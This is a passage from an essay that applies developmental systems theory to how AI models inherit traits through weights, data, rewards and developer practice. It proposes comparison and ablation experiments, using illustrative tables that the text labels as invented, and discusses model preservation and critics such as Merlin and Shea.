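To separate the channels, researchers could compare pairs of models that share one resource but not the others. The base-model field identifies shared weights, the "datasets" field identifies shared training data, and the account name usually identifies the maker. The researchers would give every model the same prompts and score how similar each pair's answers were. The scores below are invented.

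| What the pair shares | How such a pair arises | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Two makers fine-tune different base models on different data | 0.30 |
| Maker | One maker fine-tunes different base models on different data | 0.34 |
| Data | Two makers fine-tune different base models on the same data | 0.41 |
| Weights | Two makers fine-tune the same base model on different data | 0.62 |
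| All three | One maker fine-tunes the same base model twice on the same data | 0.77 |

Compared with the first row, sharing a maker adds 0.04, sharing data adds 0.11 and sharing weights adds 0.32. These add up to 0.47, which is the difference between the first and last rows, so the channels are separable in this example. If the last score were 0.90, some of the resemblance would depend on a combination of resources.

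Researchers could use licences to check the comparison. If pairs that supposedly share only weights also have the same licence unusually often, something else connects them, perhaps the same software or customers. The researchers would then have to compare pairs that are also matched for those things.

Incomplete records would be the biggest obstacle. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. Different base models have probably also learned from many of the same web pages, so even the first row would contain some shared data.

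The table covers only fine-tuned models. To study successors trained from scratch, researchers could test whether Olmo 3's answers resemble OLMo 2's more than they resemble those of other developers' models of the same size and period. If they do, and no weights passed between the two models, the similarity must come from something else Ai2 carried over, such as its data or training recipe. Repeating the comparison for many developers would show whether this happens regularly, as extended inheritance predicts.

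## The charge that the theory is holistic and explains nothing

Critics of developmental systems theory suspect that no result could count against it, because it includes so many causes that one of them will always fit. Suppose researchers found that Olmo 3's answers were no more like OLMo 2's than like those of other developers' models. A supporter of extended inheritance could reply that they had measured the wrong traits, ones that Ai2's lineage doesn't reliably rebuild. If the two models were very alike instead, the supporter could count that in the theory's favour.

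### Three complaints

Some critics complain that the theory counts everything as inherited, others that it doesn't help researchers choose what to study, and others that it only redescribes facts biologists already accept. A good answer to one complaint may not answer the others.

Sterelny's remark about Elvis Presley expresses the first complaint. In *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance*, Griesemer describes Sterelny, Smith and Dickison as critics who want to follow the theory's reasoning only part of the way. Sterelny was never wholly hostile to the theory. In the textbook *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) found that its argument against replicators has "considerable force", although Griffiths was not neutral about the theory.

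Francesca Merlin would avoid the first complaint by defining inheritance more narrowly. According to a blog post by philosomama (2015), *Merlin and Clark extending inheritance*, she requires that the transfer recur, that it run from parent to offspring rather than sideways, and that some of the parent's own material end up inside the offspring. Money handed down in a family doesn't qualify because it stays outside the body.

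Very little in AI would meet this standard. A student model trained on the answers of a rival company's model would count as having been infected rather than as having inherited anything. Even copied weights fail if "material" means matter, because copying a file moves no matter from one disk to another, whereas each new DNA molecule keeps one strand of the old one. This isn't a flaw in Merlin's account of biology, since she wrote about organisms, but her definition can't help explain why one AI model resembles another.

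Merlin also makes the second complaint. *On Griffiths and Gray's concept of expanded and diffused inheritance* (Merlin 2007) calls the theory an interesting philosophical perspective, but argues that its holism, roughly its refusal to divide inheritance into separate systems, prevents it from giving biologists better research tools or a more realistic picture of life. Shea is more sympathetic, but agrees that the theory has prompted relatively little research, despite its roots in experiments.

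He also states the third complaint, that if parity covers every cause of normal development, the theory seems to add nothing new, because nobody doubts that an animal needs gravity to grow properly. Griesemer similarly objects that the theory reunites heredity and development only in name. Shea reports that other critics think it erases useful distinctions between interacting causes, which his own version of the theory is meant to prevent.

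### Studying one cause at a time

Griffiths and Gray accepted that resources do different jobs, writing in 1994, in a passage that Shea quotes, "There is much to be said about the different roles of particular resources." They denied only that the resources fall into two fundamental kinds. A biologist can therefore accept a long list of causes and still change one at a time, as Gottlieb did when he silenced ducklings in the egg.

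This reply refutes the claim that holism makes experiments impossible. But Merlin wanted to know what the theory adds, and the reply doesn't answer her, because a biologist who had never heard of the theory could also change one cause at a time.

The theory's defenders go further and argue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that holism is more productive for research than dividing inheritance into channels. The best evidence comes from psychology, where, according to Griffiths and Hochman, Ford and Lerner's 1992 book set out a systematic research agenda for studying human development. Griffiths and Stotz add that most scientific work in this tradition has been on behaviour, including child development, while philosophers argued about genes. Shea's impression that the theory prompts little research may therefore be partly due to which fields he looked at.

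Ford and Lerner's approach does give some guidance, advising researchers to study interactions between levels, such as gene activity, growing tissue and the surroundings, rather than treating one level as the subject and the rest as background. But the tradition's most famous experiments, by Lehrman and Gottlieb, are weak evidence that the theory is productive, because both researchers were at work well before Oyama's book appeared and the theory grew out of their results.

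### What the theory explains

The complaint about redescription needs a different answer. Griffiths and Stotz reply that the theory explains developmental outcomes as results of a process in which earlier stages produce some of the causes that act later. A complete list of ingredients would leave this process out. Waddington observed that embryonic tissue can respond to certain signals only for a limited time, and that "if you've missed the bus the switch won't work". He later realised that the tissue's own state, rather than the signal, may determine what the tissue becomes.

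On this account, the same resources should sometimes produce different results if they arrive in a different order. That is a real prediction, unlike the truism that development has many causes, and it clearly holds for the main stages of AI training. If a developer trained a randomly initialized network first on 10,000 examples of good assistant answers and then on trillions of tokens of web text, the finished model would write like the web, not an assistant, even though it had received the usual training data. Within pretraining, the order of the text seems to matter much less for average scores, as experiments with the PolyPythias showed. The claim that order matters is therefore informative only if it specifies which order and which trait.

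Shea thinks the process account still misses something, and his example is an African horsefly. Its larva lives in a muddy pool that will later dry out and crack. Before it turns into a pupa, the larva drills two corkscrew spirals through the mud in opposite directions, marking out a cylinder, and settles inside. When the mud dries, the cracks run around the cylinder and leave the pupa unharmed. The larva has never encountered cracked mud, whereas a water flea can detect chemical traces of predators and grow a defensive shell in response.

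Both animals suit their surroundings, but the flea gets its information from the water, while Shea argues that the larva gets it from genes that past selection favoured. A biologist who says only that each animal and its environment form one developmental system leaves out this difference. The two cases call for different experiments, and a useful theory ought to distinguish them. The same distinction matters when an AI model refuses a request. Deleting the model's standing instructions changes its answer if they caused the refusal, but may change nothing if it learned to refuse in training.

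### Shea's narrower classes

Shea's repair divides recurring resources into three classes, each a subset of the one before. The AI examples in the table are extrapolations from his biological ones.

| Class | Biological example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Resources or interactions with an evolved function | A hermit crab's use of empty shells | Repeated use of an archive of old books |
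| Causes of differences that later generations inherit | Habitat preferences in mistle thrushes | Reused answers that mention goblins |
| Mechanisms adapted for passing on selected traits in general | DNA and the machinery that copies it | Storage built to carry chosen weights and recipes forward |

A termite mound shows where the second class begins. A young colony does better if it can move into an old mound, but changes to that mound don't spread to later colonies in other mounds. Mistle thrushes prefer the kind of habitat they grew up in. One European population became attached to parkland and, without needing any genetic difference, did better than populations attached to forest. Its young grew up in parkland and kept the preference.

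But a population that comes to prefer a new habitat loses its old preference, so habitat preferences can't accumulate improvements as DNA can. This is why Shea thinks the third class is the most interesting. It contains the resources that pass his test for inherited representations.

The classes answer the first complaint well, and they give researchers a test, which is to change a resource and see whether the difference lasts beyond one generation. According to Shea, Gray used much the same test for non-genetic inheritance. However, accepting the classes means giving up full parity. Sunlight, shells and old books are still important causes, but they no longer belong to the class of resources that resemble genes. Shea says Griffiths and his co-authors had already moved towards this weaker position in their later work.

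### Preserving a retired model

On a one-resource view of AI, a single resource, usually the weights or the data, carries nearly everything a lineage passes on. If developmental systems theory is useful, its supporters should sometimes give developers advice that people who hold the one-resource view would not, for example about preserving old models.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* also promises an interview with each retired model and a report on the model, to be stored with the weights. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

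Research is one reason to keep a model's weights. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that researchers lose access to a model for ongoing and comparative studies when the company retires it, and that the company hopes to make past models public again at some point. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praised the promise to keep the weights but wanted some practical form of access to the old models. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post added that restarting a model would cost more if the software it depends on were hard to install.

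What else a company should keep depends on what it wants to do later. The table gives inferences from how developers build models.

| Purpose | What someone would need |
|---|---|
| Get answers from the old model | Weights, tokenizer, inference code and prompt format |
| Train the old model further | All of these, plus training code and new data |
| Find out why it had a certain trait | Its training data, rewards, saved copies and logs |
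| Train a new network with the same traits | The old data and recipe, or perhaps the old model as a teacher |

For the first purpose, the two views give nearly the same advice, since the other items are small and fairly standard. They differ on the last two purposes, for which a developmental systems theorist would tell the company to keep the data, the rewards and the records of what the engineers tried. A promise to keep weights doesn't cover these, although a company may well keep them for its own reasons.

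The last row suggests a test. One team gets the old weights and the software to run them, along with ordinary web text. A second team gets the lineage's data, code and rewards, but no weights. Both train several new networks from random starting weights and try to reproduce the traits the old models shared. If the first team did just as well as the second on a wide range of traits, that would seriously weaken the theory, because the old weights would be enough to rebuild the lineage without its other resources.

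There is little evidence, and it points both ways. Yang and Park found that poor models learned part of a good model's ability from its activations but not from its outputs, which suggests that a model's saved outputs do not substitute well for whatever produced its ability. But anyone who has the weights can compute the activations, so stored weights may help to rebuild a lineage more than the theory's supporters would expect.

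### Removing an unwanted trait

Someone who thinks models inherit traits through data would remove a bad habit by cleaning the data. A developmental systems theorist would warn that another resource might restore it. Suppose a habit can return through either reused answers or a reward, and a developer trains new models from scratch with each removed. The figures for this example are invented.

| What the developer removes | Appearances of the habit per 1,000 answers |
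|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 |
| The reused answers | 3.8 |
| The reward | 3.7 |
| Both | 0.2 |

Removing either one alone hardly helps, so a developer who ran only the second and third tests might conclude that neither mattered. Geneticists have the same difficulty when two genes can do the same job, because an animal that loses only one of them looks normal.

Testing every combination soon requires many training runs. Four suspected sources give 16 combinations, or 48 runs with three seeds each. A smaller experiment removes all four sources, then restores each one on its own. With an unchanged model for comparison, this takes six conditions and 18 runs. It finds any source that can restore the habit alone, but it misses habits that need two sources at once.

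OpenAI's goblins fit the warning fairly well, because they returned after the company retired the Nerdy personality. But OpenAI's later fix changed the reward and the data together, so it can't replace these tests.

The experiments with number lists show a different failure, in which a trait gets through in the filtered data itself, in a form the filter can't recognise. A supporter of the data-only view could fairly say that this calls for a better filter, not a second channel.

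A single successful clean-up wouldn't count against developmental systems theory, because a supporter could say that this particular trait had only one source. But if researchers chose, say, 40 traits in advance from several lineages trained from scratch, and cleaning the data alone permanently removed nearly all of them, the theory's long list of inherited resources would explain very little. Researchers would have to choose the traits in advance, because otherwise a supporter could keep only the cases that fit the theory.

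Even if the theorist's warning proved right, the theory might deserve little credit, because a good engineer whose first repair fails will look for another source of the fault without having read Oyama. So extended inheritance could be true of AI models without helping anyone build them.

### Imitating another developer

An outsider who downloads a model's weights doesn't need to know how its makers worked. The many fine-tuned models on Hugging Face show that people can continue such a lineage without joining the company that began it. Here the one-resource view is the better guide, since it implies that an outsider only needs to get the weights.

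Someone who has only a published recipe is in a harder position. Hugging Face found the fault in SmolLM3 by comparing the model's test scores with an older model's, and an outsider with the same code might not have known to do that. But Hugging Face then described the episode in its playbook, so some of the practice is now published. A coding agent may supply more of it to anyone who pays for one.

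To find out whether practice matters beyond the written recipe, a developer could give five outside teams its data and code and forbid them to ask questions. It would also train the model five times itself. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, chance alone would give the difference between the two averages a standard deviation of

0.5 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.32 points

A gap of 0.3 points would then mean little, while a gap of two points would suggest that something was missing from the files. The developer would have to include teams whose runs failed, because knowing how to rescue a run is a large part of the skill in question.

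The theory's claim about practice would be wrong if outsiders could produce models that matched the developer's in scores, manner and typical faults, without failing more often. The outsiders should include people with little experience of training large models, since experts bring habits from their previous jobs. Kimi K2, which started from DeepSeek-V3's architecture, shows that one company can successfully use another's published design. It doesn't show that practice is unnecessary, because Kimi's developers already had plenty of experience.

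A supporter could accept a negative result here by taking practice off the list of inherited resources, just as biologists leave vitamin C off the list for mammals that make their own. Doing this once would be reasonable, but if data and code also had to come off after similar tests, only one resource would remain, and the supporter would have conceded the one-resource view.

### Evolutionary developmental biology as a guide to design

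A theory can also be useful by suggesting things to build. Erden and Faltings argued in 2025 that machine learning shares the assumptions and limitations of the Modern Synthesis, the mid-twentieth-century combination of Darwin's theory with genetics. They want AI designers to learn instead from evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how changes in development produce new forms of organism.

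They presented two designs for learning systems based on three principles from that field. Regulatory connections let some parts control when others act, as some genes switch other genes on and off. Somatic variation and selection means producing many variants within one body and keeping those that work, much as the immune system multiplies cells that recognise an infection. Weak linkage means connecting parts through simple signals, so one part can change without forcing changes in all the others.

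Erden and Faltings say their designs resolve several major limitations of current machine learning. If so, ideas about development have already produced something more concrete than a new description. But two designs assessed by their inventors are only a start. The language models in the experiments and developers' records above are ordinary networks trained by gradient descent, so their success is not evidence for the developmental principles behind these designs.

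Success for the designs would also provide little support for extended inheritance. Biologists who study the evolution of development have mostly traced it to genes, and Erden and Faltings' principles concern how a single system learns, not what one model generation passes to the next. It is easier to settle whether the principles improve learning. Researchers with no stake in the outcome could give one of the new designs and a conventional network the same data and computing power, then compare what each learned.
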